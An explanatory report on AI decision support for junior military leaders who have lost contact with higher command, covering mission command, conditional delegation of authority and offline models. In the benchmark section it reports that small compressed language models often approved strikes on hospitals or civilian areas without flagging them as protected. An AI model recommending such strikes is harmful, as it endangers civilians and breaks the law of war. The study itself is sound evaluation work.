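# AI Decision Support for Junior Military Leaders Cut Off from Higher Command

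## Junior leaders, mission command and AI decision support

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers options or recommendations to a person who decides. Large military headquarters already use such systems, and armed forces now want to give them to junior leaders, meaning officers and non-commissioned officers who command at company level or below. A sergeant typically leads a squad of about ten soldiers, a lieutenant a platoon of thirty or forty, and a captain a company of up to two hundred. None of them has much of a staff, so they depend on higher headquarters for intelligence, planning and often permission to use the heavier weapons. An enemy who jams radios and strikes command posts from far away may cut off that support in the middle of a fight. Disconnected operations means fighting while the link to higher command is down, patchy, too limited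 to carry much data, or switched off to avoid detection.

In combat these leaders decide which way to move, where to place their weapons, when to call for artillery and on what, whether to press an attack or break it off, and what to do with people who surrender. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how to command, describes a case in which a corporal decided when to attack and when to stop killing, with nobody to ask. On 8 October 1918, in the Argonne Forest, German fire killed the lieutenant who led Corporal Alvin York's platoon. A sergeant took over and sent several squads around the flank to get behind the machine guns. They captured some seventy Germans, but then another machine gun killed six of the Americans and wounded three. York was now the highest-ranking man unhurt, with seven soldiers left to command. He attacked the hill. A captured German battalion commander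 offered to make the others surrender if York stopped shooting, and York accepted. He brought back 132 prisoners.

### Mission command

In mission command, superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The idea goes back to Prussia, where reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a way to command large armies across long battlefields after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. They came to think that the commander on the spot often understood the fight better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, promoted *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". His orders named the objective and left the tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote the idea into its regulations in 1888.

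Mission command arose in good part because technology had made armies too spread out and too fast for one person to direct a battle from the centre. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* takes up this explanation in asking how newer technology will affect the practice. American regulations of 1905 followed the same reasoning, warning officers against detailed instructions where an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way. Because mission command was partly an answer to slow communications, it suits a battlefield where communications are jammed. This also explains why some writers since the 1990s have expected fast digital networks to end the practice.

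The U.S. Army now defines mission command as its approach to commanding forces that lets subordinates make decisions and carry out their tasks without central direction, to the degree "appropriate to the situation". Each commander must therefore judge how much freedom to give. A commander can give much more freedom in a pursuit than in a river crossing under fire, which requires many units to coordinate closely. The Army also tells commanders to consider the unit's training, the trust between its members, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how a unit may use force, often stricter than the law) and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. A commander who expects hard legal questions may therefore keep more of the decisions while still in contact with subordinates.

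Subordinates leave headquarters with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that should exist when it ends. It has to let people act without further orders when the plan no longer fits. The Army wants the commander to write it personally, deliver it face to face where possible, and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. A lieutenant should therefore know what both the captain and the battalion commander above the captain want. A lieutenant who is ordered to hold a bridge, and knows the purpose is to keep enemy armour off the coast road, can work out what to do next if the bridge has already been destroyed.

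The U.S. Army treats initiative within that intent as a duty. Subordinates must depart from their orders when they cannot reach their commander or would otherwise miss a fleeting opportunity, and must report when they can. They should first consider whether the action furthers the intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The manual's main example is the night of 9 July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, cut communication lines and blocked roads, and some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. York and the paratroopers are successes chosen to teach doctrine, so they show what initiative can achieve but not how often it fails.

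Mission command depends on trust, which the Army says has few shortcuts. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they have watched, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect support for an honest mistake. Both sides learn this in training, where a lieutenant's mistakes do little harm. The Army has struggled to put this into practice. General Stephen Townsend, who headed its training and doctrine command, conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere". An analysis of 52 student research projects at the U.S. Army War College, published in the college's journal War Room, identified overly bureaucratic routines on home bases as one of the obstacles. Issuing software will not make mission command a habit in an army that has trouble practising it at home.

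### The decision cycle, decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the case for AI rests on speed. The usual way to describe speed in command is the decision cycle, or OODA loop, developed by John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel who began by studying decisions in air combat. In this cycle, a leader repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. For example, a platoon leader uses a small drone to observe three vehicles in a tree line, then orients by working out what they are and why they are there, given the ground, past experience and the captain's intent. The leader then decides on a course of action (a proposed way of carrying out the mission, with its forces, timing and route) and acts by giving orders. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Boyd held that the side that goes through the cycle faster and more coherently gains the advantage, because its opponent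 keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed.

Orientation is the most important step in Boyd's theory, and faster observation does not guarantee better orientation. Software can sort more sensor data than any person can, but its interpretation of that data depends on past examples and fixed parameters. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* includes a warning that this dependence may narrow the interpretations a commander considers.

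The Maven Smart System, which American forces use, is a good example of decision support. According to Matei and Reed's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025), its algorithms combine data from several sensors, pick out objects that look like military equipment and give analysts a prioritised picture of enemy forces. Newer versions add a language model, so operators can ask questions in ordinary words and receive draft courses of action, though a person still chooses what to attack. Defense.info's *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (2026) presents this as directly supporting mission command, because units that understand the situation sooner can act sooner within their commander's intent.

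An autonomous weapon makes that choice itself. Undark describes lethal autonomous weapons as arms that could identify and kill someone without human approval. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until a target appears. It becomes a lethal autonomous weapon if its software selects the target and starts the attack, but the same drone is a remotely guided weapon if an operator watches the video and picks the target.

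Military writers often express this as a person's place relative to "the loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. Air University's *Accelerating Decision Making Through Human Machine Teaming* describes the two looser arrangements: a human on the loop can veto an action that will otherwise go ahead, and with a human out of the loop the machine decides everything. Decision support formally belongs in the first category, but the distinction is less firm in practice. A lieutenant who approves every recommendation within two seconds is formally in the loop but contributes about as much as someone on it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* grades autonomy in levels and lists, as one hazard, that people defer to a system because it seems reliable. Some rules and arguments about autonomous weapons are therefore also relevant to software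 that only recommends.

### Dalrymple's statement of the problem

Dash Dalrymple connected these topics in *Applying Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, a 2024 thesis at Air University, the U.S. Air Force's centre for officer education. This account relies on the summary in Air University's *Mission Command*, an annotated list of papers with the same title as the Army manual. Dalrymple argues that as forces spread out, junior officers will have to act on commander's intent whenever they lose contact with higher headquarters. AI can speed up their decision cycle, but Dalrymple argues that it lacks human reasoning and cannot comprehend subjective principles such as military necessity and proportionality. Military necessity permits the measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided the law of war does not forbid them. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would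 be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

A cut-off lieutenant has the most to gain from a fast digital assistant, but has no lawyer, staff or superior to supply the judgement it lacks. Dalrymple adds that handing decisions to AI removes a human subordinate who could refuse an unethical order, and recommends building conservative ethical frameworks into the software and giving its operators formal ethics training.

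How much of this applies to decision support depends on what "handing over" means. If the lieutenant weighs the civilian harm against the military gain, it matters little that the software, like a map, has no grasp of proportionality. Dalrymple's worry then holds only where leaders adopt the output without doing that weighing. Experiments can test whether leaders do this under pressure. Even software that cannot judge whether harm is excessive may still help to estimate how many people are in a building, which a lieutenant making the judgement alone would want to know.

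Matthew North's *Can Machines Have Ethics?*, a 2025 thesis on the same Air University list, describes much the same danger. North discusses TITAN, an Army ground station that filters large datasets and alerts soldiers to critical targets. He argues that AI cannot weigh factors such as collateral damage, the historical significance of a site or the risk of escalation, and that the serious risk arises when soldiers accept its recommendations by default. Johnson, in a 2022 article on AI and the decision cycle, goes considerably further, denying that AI can reliably or safely even complement human understanding of the strategic environment. He wrote before language models entered command systems such as Maven, so his verdict on what the technology can do needs checking against newer systems. His point that command depends on understanding a situation, and not only on processing data about it,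 still applies.

### The case that AI strengthens initiative

Other officers on the Air University list expect AI to give the lowest levels more initiative. Majors Minnenne Holloway and Bridget Pantaleon argued in 2024 that software which forecasts enemy movements and recommends courses of action empowers people at the tactical edge, the part of a force nearest the enemy. Captain Elizabeth McLamb argued in 2020 that a leader working alone has time to think through perhaps one or two plans, while machine learning can generate and evaluate thousands, letting subordinates seize an advantage faster than unaided people could. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald added in 2025 that a common operating picture, a shared display of where everyone is, lets subordinate commanders act independently without losing track of one another.

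Drawing on research into information overload, Matei and Reed note that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. They argue that AI should therefore condense the data that flows up from the field and send back only what each leader needs. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian captain east of Bakhmut sees a single relevant alert, a suspected armoured column three kilometres to the north, and requests a strike through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an American infantry company in 2028. Its captain uses drone, satellite and terrain data to identify the key terrain and assigns a platoon to it. Algorithms propose areas in which to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine the proposals and give the orders.

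These scenes illustrate the benefit, but they fit the cut-off junior leader poorly. The captain at Bakhmut is a brigade intelligence officer with a brigade's resources, and DELTA is a cloud-based system. Jensen and Kwon's company commander receives satellite data in real time. McDonald's shared picture also needs a network to stay current. McLamb writes about battle managers in the Air Force's command network, whose work differs considerably from a platoon leader's. The optimistic case is therefore strongest for junior leaders who are still connected and needs further argument to cover those who are cut off.

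Its supporters attach conditions. Holloway and Pantaleon warn of biased data and of algorithms that drift from their intended function, and want human judgement to stay in charge. McLamb wants operators to learn the software's gaps and weaknesses, and senior commanders to delegate authority explicitly and resist the central control that a good network makes possible. Several other officers on the list worry more about the temptation to centralise than about the software's ethics. Captain Stephanie Albanese wrote in 2025 that senior commanders who see the same data as their subordinates may have little reason to delegate. Major Salvatore Corrado, in the same year, described senior leaders who watch the data feeds and step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, which weakens both trust and the subordinate's habit of making decisions. Jamming stops this interference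 at once, but a lieutenant with little practice in making decisions must then decide alone.

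## How lost communications move decisions to junior leaders

When a junior leader loses radio contact with higher command, she has more decisions to make, but her power to order an attack stays the same unless a superior arranged beforehand for it to widen. Armed forces call this power engagement authority and assign it to a specified level of command. A force that expects to lose contact therefore has to settle in advance who may make which decisions without it.

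### Why forces disperse

A busy command post emits radio signals almost constantly, and an enemy can locate it by measuring the direction of those signals from two places and finding where the lines cross. Drones can also see the antennas, generators, vehicles and people gathered there. Once the enemy has the location, long-range missiles or artillery may strike before the staff can move. U.S. Army planners are redesigning command posts to be more dispersed and mobile, and War on the Rocks reports that they are learning from how Ukrainian forces hide and quickly relocate. A smaller staff needs less equipment and emits less, but has fewer people to take over if it loses a section chief during a crisis.

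The U.S. Air Force has long directed the aircraft of a whole theatre of war from one air operations centre. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) acknowledges that an enemy who disrupted or destroyed that centre would seriously harm Air Force operations. Part of the Air Force's answer is Agile Combat Employment, in which aircraft, crews and support teams move between bases quickly enough to stay ahead of enemy targeting. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) tells commanders to expect these units to lose contact with higher headquarters, and to establish their authorities and responsibilities before operations begin.

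The Marine Corps reached a similar position in planning for war at sea. For a generation, American planners designed their forces on the assumption that they would control the sea, have air superiority and be able to rely on their communications. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tentative Manual for Expeditionary Advanced Base Operations* (2023) treats those assumptions as outdated. Expeditionary advanced bases are temporary, sparsely equipped positions on or near a coast, well within range of enemy weapons. From them, small units watch the sea, threaten enemy ships, or refuel and rearm friendly ships and aircraft. The Marine Corps recognises that commanders want larger formations for safety, but argues that many small, scattered units are safer against an enemy with sensors everywhere and precise long-range weapons. It also expects these units to upset the enemy's cost calculations, because each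 one is hard to find and relatively cheap.

Dispersal makes communications both more necessary and more dangerous. Units spread along a coast need radios to combine their fire, but each transmission may reveal a position. The Marine Corps requires these units to communicate reliably with higher headquarters despite jamming, but it also warns that headquarters may strictly limit transmissions. Planners can ease this conflict by keeping messages short and timing them carefully, but a unit that obeys an order to stay silent cuts itself off from higher command.

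### How links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a radio is trying to receive. Radio signals weaken quickly with distance, so a weak jammer near the receiver can drown out a much stronger transmitter far away. The link may therefore fail in only one direction. A captain close to the jammer may hear nothing while her battalion, farther away, still receives her reports and assumes she can hear its replies.

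The cause of lost communications could look ordinary, as in a fictional case in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025). Captain Smith commands an advanced base armed with anti-ship missiles and anti-aircraft batteries on a sparsely populated Japanese island, and has been out of contact with higher headquarters for two days. An officer who monitors enemy signals reports that a fishing trawler off the coast is interfering with radio and satellite links. Smith turns on a mobile phone, which the rules normally forbid. The phone might restore contact, but it might also reveal the base's location.

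Evidence from real combat is less specific. According to Military Times in July 2026, analysts studying the war in Ukraine have documented units that had to adapt after Russian electronic warfare disrupted their communications. Small-unit leaders made consequential decisions with incomplete information and limited guidance. The article identifies no unit, place or date and describes no specific decision. It supports the view that such isolation happens, but leaves open how long it lasts and whether any of these leaders ordered strikes that would normally have needed a superior's approval. It also notes that leaders in these moments had plenty of information but lacked certainty, so losing touch with headquarters does not always leave a leader short of data.

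### How authority reaches the junior leader

Higher commanders initially keep some decisions for themselves. The U.S. Air Force considers nuclear operations, and certain offensive cyber and space operations, poorly suited to delegation because they demand uniformity. Its commanders may also keep a decision because it carries strategic risk, uses scarce resources, or requires knowledge that subordinates lack. Many operational decisions stay with the most senior commanders unless a written order specifically delegates them. If the order does not mention a decision, a subordinate should not assume permission to make it.

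Practical limits also keep decisions at higher headquarters. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, explains that air headquarters usually keep planning and tasking to themselves because subordinate headquarters lack the authorities, systems or manpower for it. Decision support software could make up for some of the missing systems and manpower, but only a commander can grant the authority.

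Keeping authority at too high a level can endanger lives even when all communications links work. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near the Bosnian town of Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, and a gunship later joined them. The UN Secretary-General's special representative had the authority to approve a strike, but he spent several hours seeking a political solution while the shelling injured many French soldiers. When he finally approved the strike, it was cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and difficulty finding the targets again. The Air Force uses the case to show the danger of keeping authority at too high a level. However, the representative was also weighing political consequences that the pilots could not see, which is a common reason for leaving such decisions to senior officials.

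Commanders who want to avoid such delays can delegate in advance. The U.S. Air Force uses the term conditions-based authorities for powers that a commander writes into an approved plan and that take effect in stated circumstances. These powers are often limited in duration. *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* makes the central commander responsible for specifying and delegating them for use in contested environments. Delegating too little authority may push a subordinate to exceed it, and delegating too much may lead to chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

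A maintenance group in Hawaii tried the method on a small scale. Its commander issued a directive defining which authorities the unit would pass down the chain, so maintainers knew what they could decide for themselves under specific conditions (Blice and Walker, 2025, *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen*). The same format could cover an attack, but a wrong decision about a repair is usually much easier to correct.

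Commanders often delegate through a mission-type order, which states the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to the subordinate. The order can also specify which delegated powers are permanent, temporary or conditional. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American headquarters running the air campaign sent a mission-type order to Brigadier General Lee Downer's wing in Turkey. It gave him three broad tasks: attack air bases in northern Iraq, tie down Iraqi ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Downer planned the attacks, and his wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The headquarters kept authority over his plans and occasionally assigned him specific missions.

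Downer was a general with his own planning staff, and the Air Force still delegates mainly to people in his position. A theatre commander may delegate the authority to plan and run whole operations down to about the level of a wing, which typically has thousands of people. Even this delegation is conditional, and the Air Force prefers central control. It wants any level that receives this authority to have adequate staff, expertise, resources and communications, and a captain in the field has little of any of these. She can instead receive execution authority, which lets her adapt her assigned tasks on a superior's behalf.

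The condition that triggers a delegation needs careful wording, because "loss of communications" could mean one missed call or a day of silence. An order might instead specify thirty minutes without a reply on any assigned radio, which a tired officer can check with a watch. The battalion also needs to know when the condition has been met, but it may not if the link fails in only one direction. At a 2019 symposium, Air Force Brigadier General David Kumashiro said that people at the edge of the force must understand what authorities they have when the enemy disconnects them, C4ISRNET reported. The U.S. Air Force recommends that subordinates explain their orders back to the commander and confirm receipt. It also admits that it had no mechanisms to prevent misunderstandings about delegated authority.

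Once the condition is met, the subordinate works from the commander's intent and two kinds of limit, which the Air Force calls restraints (things the subordinate must not do) and constraints (things the subordinate must do). The Air Force complains that commanders in recent wars reduced this freedom to contracts of the form "if this, then you can do that", and it wants subordinates to have more latitude. Conditions-based authorities look much like those contracts. This tension matters less when decisions about how a unit moves and fights are kept separate from decisions about how much civilian harm its leader may accept. A captain needs latitude to choose a route because nobody can foresee every obstacle. A firm rule on civilian harm helps because she can recall it under fire and her superiors can later check whether she followed it.

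The same distinction limits the duty of U.S. Army leaders to take initiative when they cannot reach a superior. The U.S. Air Force stresses that mission command does not let subordinates act outside their superior's legal authority or accept more risk than the superior allows. The captain may use her initiative to change how she carries out her mission, but not to exceed the limit her orders set on civilian harm.

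When the link returns, the leader reports what happened and hands temporary powers back up the chain. The Air Force wants command arrangements that let authority move quickly in both directions as conditions change. A patchy link makes this difficult. If contact returns for two minutes during an attack, the captain needs to know whether she must stop and ask permission, and whether her extra authority resumes when the link drops again. A good order would cover both points in advance.

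### A captain, a mortar and a farm compound

Suppose a captain commanding an infantry company loses contact with her battalion for six hours. During that time, a mortar in a farm compound fires on one of her platoons. Three to eight civilians may be in the compound, according to a count that is five hours old. Her orders let her approve only strikes she expects to harm no civilians, and she has no conditional authority beyond that. The limit also applies to return fire.

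With a working link, she could ask the battalion for a newer count, legal advice and a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of the civilian harm an attack would cause). She could also ask a commander with wider authority to approve the strike. Without the link, she has to judge whether a strike falls within her own authority. The lowest figure in the old count is three civilians in the compound. To approve an attack, she would need good reason to believe they have left, or a weapon whose effects would not reach them.

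Without further permission, she can still move the platoon under cover or out of range, send a small drone to look at the compound, or try to reach the battalion by another route. Each option has drawbacks. Moving soldiers under mortar fire may expose them, and a drone cannot count people inside a house.

Her battalion commander could have planned for this in an order before the operation. The order might have said that after an hour without contact, a company commander whose soldiers are under effective fire may approve a lawful attack with a stated level of expected civilian harm. Without that clause, her platoon may stay under fire, as the French did at Bihac, while nobody who can approve a strike knows it is needed. The clause would let the company commander decide whether to accept civilian deaths, but it would not update the five-hour-old count used to make that decision.

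### How good networks pull decisions upward

All this assumes that commanders delegate decisions at some point. Corrado and Albanese warn in their papers on the Air University list that a good network lets commanders see what their subordinates see, which tempts them to keep making the decisions themselves. In a 2021 paper on a possible conflict over Taiwan, Captain Esther Yoon adds that advanced command systems are often meant to connect every platform to one central operations centre. Responsibility then spreads across a large staff, individuals become averse to risk, and people lower in the chain of command stop acting on their own. She recommends that forces operate semi-autonomously under mission-type orders from the outset.

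All three make arguments about how people behave, and Air University's summaries of their papers include no count of how often senior leaders intervene. The U.S. Air Force offers some support by conceding that centralisation at all levels characterised its operations in recent decades, while it continued to praise decentralisation in its doctrine.

Senior headquarters were directing tactical details long before live data feeds existed, so networks cannot be the whole cause. In 1972, Strategic Air Command planned most of the B-52 raids on Hanoi from its headquarters in Nebraska. It sent the bombers in from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, restricted their defensive manoeuvres, and prescribed the angle of their turns after releasing their bombs. Crews knew these instructions contributed to their losses, but the command would not take their advice. The North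 Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The Air Force blames habits the command had formed while preparing for nuclear war, which required strict obedience.

Commanders who expect to be punished for a subordinate's mistake also have a strong reason to keep the decision themselves, and a live feed lets them do so. A battalion commander who would have to answer for civilian deaths, for example, may prefer to give the captain no conditional authority and hope that the radio keeps working.

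The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) proposes that commanders at every level share the same picture while subordinates make their own decisions within the commander's intent. The proposal draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of coupling, or how closely the parts of a system depend on one another, and would couple information tightly and decisions loosely. But a shared picture tempts senior commanders to step in, so the arrangement depends on restraint that a network cannot provide. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, gave Military Times a practical reason for that restraint, saying that someone on the ground who understands the terrain and the people there is worth more than any feed.

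Senior commanders can delegate while they still have contact with their subordinates. In 2019 and 2020, the U.S. air headquarters responsible for the Middle East gave its subordinate command in Afghanistan mission-type orders and let it take over planning functions that the headquarters normally kept. The Mitchell Institute describes this as an experiment that was possible because several favorable conditions coincided. The experiment involved two large headquarters, so it is weak evidence of how a battalion would treat a captain.

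### China's different reason for decision support

American supporters of decision support usually present it as help for subordinates whom commanders already want to trust, but in China, distrust of officers' abilities appears to be part of the appeal. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, concludes that decision support is particularly important to the Chinese military because it sees such systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the researchers say that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope AI will make up for the military's limited combat experience.

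The requests are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants to try than of its reasons or of what its units now use. They exclude classified projects. Many are for small sums and most set deadlines of a few months, which suggests that they are for experiments. War on the Rocks attributes the point about weak officers to the procurement documents themselves. But the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote in their discussion of command cover functions, such as predicting events and combining intelligence about a target, and not the quality of officers. The point is therefore more likely to come from the researchers' wider reading of Chinese military thinking.

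Several of the requests would suit a more centralised style of command. One calls for controlling more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Another describes a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable communications to coordinate fire and reconnaissance across the force. Probasco and colleagues note that decision support can centralise command as well as inform it. A Chinese company commander who relied on such a cloud would lose its advice when the link failed. An army that had bought the software because it doubted its officers would then have to rely on their unaided judgement.

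## How AI shortens the decision cycle and what fails without a network

Decision support software can save a junior leader time at every stage of the decision cycle: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Most of this software relies on data from other units, and much of it relies on computers far from the fight. When the network fails, a leader's own tablet or laptop can still do some of this work, though often with old data.

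*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of decision-support software. Two need a network: sharing data with other users and exchanging information directly with other military systems. The other four, including building displays for a particular user and automating the steps that carry out a decision, can run at least partly on one machine. Once the link fails, however, they have only the data that had already arrived and whatever the unit collects itself.

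### Observing and orienting

Software helps a leader observe by turning drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted radio signals and position reports from friendly units into a map of likely enemy vehicles, or an alert when something new appears. A cut-off platoon leader still has video from her own small drone, and a computer can keep searching it for vehicles. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the software company Scaleout, explains that a disconnected device in his company's design keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. Until then, it cannot receive an updated model that recognises a new type of enemy vehicle.

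Data from outside the unit goes out of date quickly. An enemy vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres from its marked position after half an hour. Friendly units move too, so an outdated map may show empty ground where a neighbouring platoon has since taken cover. If the map does not display the age of each report, a six-hour-old symbol looks as reliable as a new one.

An enemy can also supply false data. War on the Rocks warns that decoy formations and spoofed signals, which imitate real transmissions, can mislead a headquarters without any attack on its software. A connected headquarters can compare a suspicious signal with satellite images or another unit's drone video. A platoon on its own may have only one or two sensors for that check.

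To help a leader orient, software combines these observations with intelligence reports, terrain data and doctrine, and returns an interpretation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an air defender who receives a list of aircraft that might be threats and of friendly units that could intercept them. In a large headquarters, each staff section maintains a running estimate, a continually updated assessment of its field, such as supply or intelligence. A captain has few people to do this, so software that keeps these estimates current could help her a great deal, but only while reports keep arriving.

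Reference documents are still useful after the link fails. A manual that describes an enemy vehicle will still be correct after a day without contact, but a report of the vehicle's location probably will not be. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches stored documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) is about image analysts who must compare what they see with technical manuals hundreds of pages long, often without access to outside computers.

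*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models interpret a situation when reports are missing or contradict one another. The researchers built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, asked nine models for a course of action in each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the force's own troops. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with a fifth of the information removed, 0.74 with two fifths removed and 0.52 with three fifths removed. Replacing two fifths of the tactical facts with conflicting reports lowered its score more than removing two fifths of the information did, to 0.48.

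The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. When details about terrain and civilians were missing, they often just compared troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. Three of the nine models tested also graded the answers, using checklists from military law experts. Human experts checked the grading on only 27 scenarios. The fall in a model's score as information disappears is therefore better evidence than the exact score.

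### Deciding and acting

Decision-support software takes the mission, the available forces and limits such as fuel, range and time, and returns courses of action, sometimes ranked. With the U.S. Army's experimental COA-GPT, leaders show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and a generative model then proposes plans. Army researchers took it to an exercise in California in July 2026. They aim to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, published by DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service.

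GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, handles a narrower decision. It assigns a target to an available artillery unit based on the type of target, its position and the range, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*.

Both kinds of program need current information about units the leader does not control. If a mortar section last reported forty rounds and has since fired thirty, a plan that requires forty will fail. Even connected headquarters struggle to get such information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that getting access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because units keep much of the data in their own slides and spreadsheets. The Army's supply reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A cut-off leader starts with these gaps, and they widen the longer the leader is out of contact.

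Software helps a leader act by turning a decision into correctly formatted orders, sending them and tracking the results. Once a person approves a target, the Maven Smart System can pass the target information and firing orders directly to the Army's artillery control system. A lost link disrupts this stage most, because an order has no effect if the gun crew never receives it. GIS Arta's users can connect through military radios, mobile phones or the Starlink satellite service, so jamming one may leave another open.

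If software stores messages until the link returns, a request for artillery fire may arrive twenty minutes late, after the target has left and friendly soldiers have moved in. Such messages need an expiry time, after which the leader has to confirm them again.

A cut-off company may still be able to connect its own devices. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps is interested in networks that do not depend on remote data centres (the cloud). The software firm Ditto says it can build them from whatever connections a customer already has. A captain could use such a network to share drone detections among her platoons. It would not bring her new information from the battalion, and its transmissions could still reveal where her soldiers are.

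### What runs on a laptop or tablet

Mapping software already works well offline. Users of the Ukrainian military app TacticMap can download maps in advance, then mark positions with NATO symbols and plan without an internet connection, according to the developer's App Store description. Kropyva, a mapping app from the volunteer group Army SOS, also shows terrain heights, distances and the front line. HelloUA (2024) reports that the app updates the front line every day, and UNITED24 Media reports that a member of the group regularly sends troops new maps. A soldier who missed three days of updates could still measure the distance to a ridge but would see the front line as it was three days earlier. These apps do fixed calculations on stored data, so they are much less demanding to run than a language model.

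A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a device must hold in memory to run the model. Developers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with three billion weights needs about 6 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 GB at 4 bits. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that local models scale poorly to small devices, which may make them unfeasible in field operations. It suggests that simpler language services, such as summarising text, could run on a local server.

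Companies now offer language models that work without a network. In July 2025 EdgeRunner AI released a free test version of an assistant for American military users that runs offline on Windows or Mac computers, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025). ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026) describes a small device that switches from cloud models to local ones when the link drops, and that its maker has demonstrated in military exercises. A leader using such a device could start getting weaker advice just as she loses contact with anyone who could check it, so she needs a clear signal when the device switches.

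Published tests provide much stronger evidence for using local models to look things up than for using them to choose a plan. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) took a publicly released OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights and trained it on 1.6 million records drawn from military material. They compared it with GPT-5, a leading cloud model at the time, on questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Testing both models at three levels of reasoning effort gave twelve comparisons. The local model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, with no statistically significant difference in the other seven.

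Some of those seven results are weak evidence of equal ability. On the 142 cyber questions, at medium effort, the local model's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the test was too small to rule out chance. One of the two clear losses was in battlefield medicine at the highest effort, which an isolated platoon might badly need advice on. FitzGerald and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, and they keep the questions secret, though they offer American service members and civil servants an audit. The questions also have correct answers in official publications, unlike the question of whether a particular platoon should attack now or wait for darkness.

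The same researchers timed the original OpenAI model on ordinary laptops. It produced 95 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. Answers in their tests averaged 2,625 tokens, including the model's reasoning, so an answer would take about half a minute on the Pro and nearly two minutes on the Air, plus the time to process the question. That is fast enough to look up a procedure but slow for someone under fire.

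Li and colleagues tested decisions instead of knowledge, using three much smaller models with roughly three or four billion weights each. On a gaming laptop, these models took 27–31 seconds per decision and scored 0.17–0.22. Compressing them to 4 bits per weight cut the time to 17–20 seconds, but their scores fell to 0.10–0.15, and the share of decisions that complied with the law of war fell from 31–39% to 7.5–14.5%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without noting that these were protected.

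Li and colleagues conclude that such models are unusable in real time, partly because they rarely answered within five seconds. That limit seems too strict for a platoon leader planning an attack, who can often wait half a minute. The models' poor answers are a much better reason to reject them. But the test did not include a model of EdgeRunner's size, and at least one of the three small models dates from 2024, so newer or larger local models may do considerably better.

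Electrical power is another limit. The laptop's graphics processor drew about 150 watts. A large laptop battery holds roughly 100 watt-hours, so at that rate it would last about forty minutes. It would last much longer if used only for brief, occasional questions, but constant analysis of drone video would require spare batteries or a generator, which would add weight or noise.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

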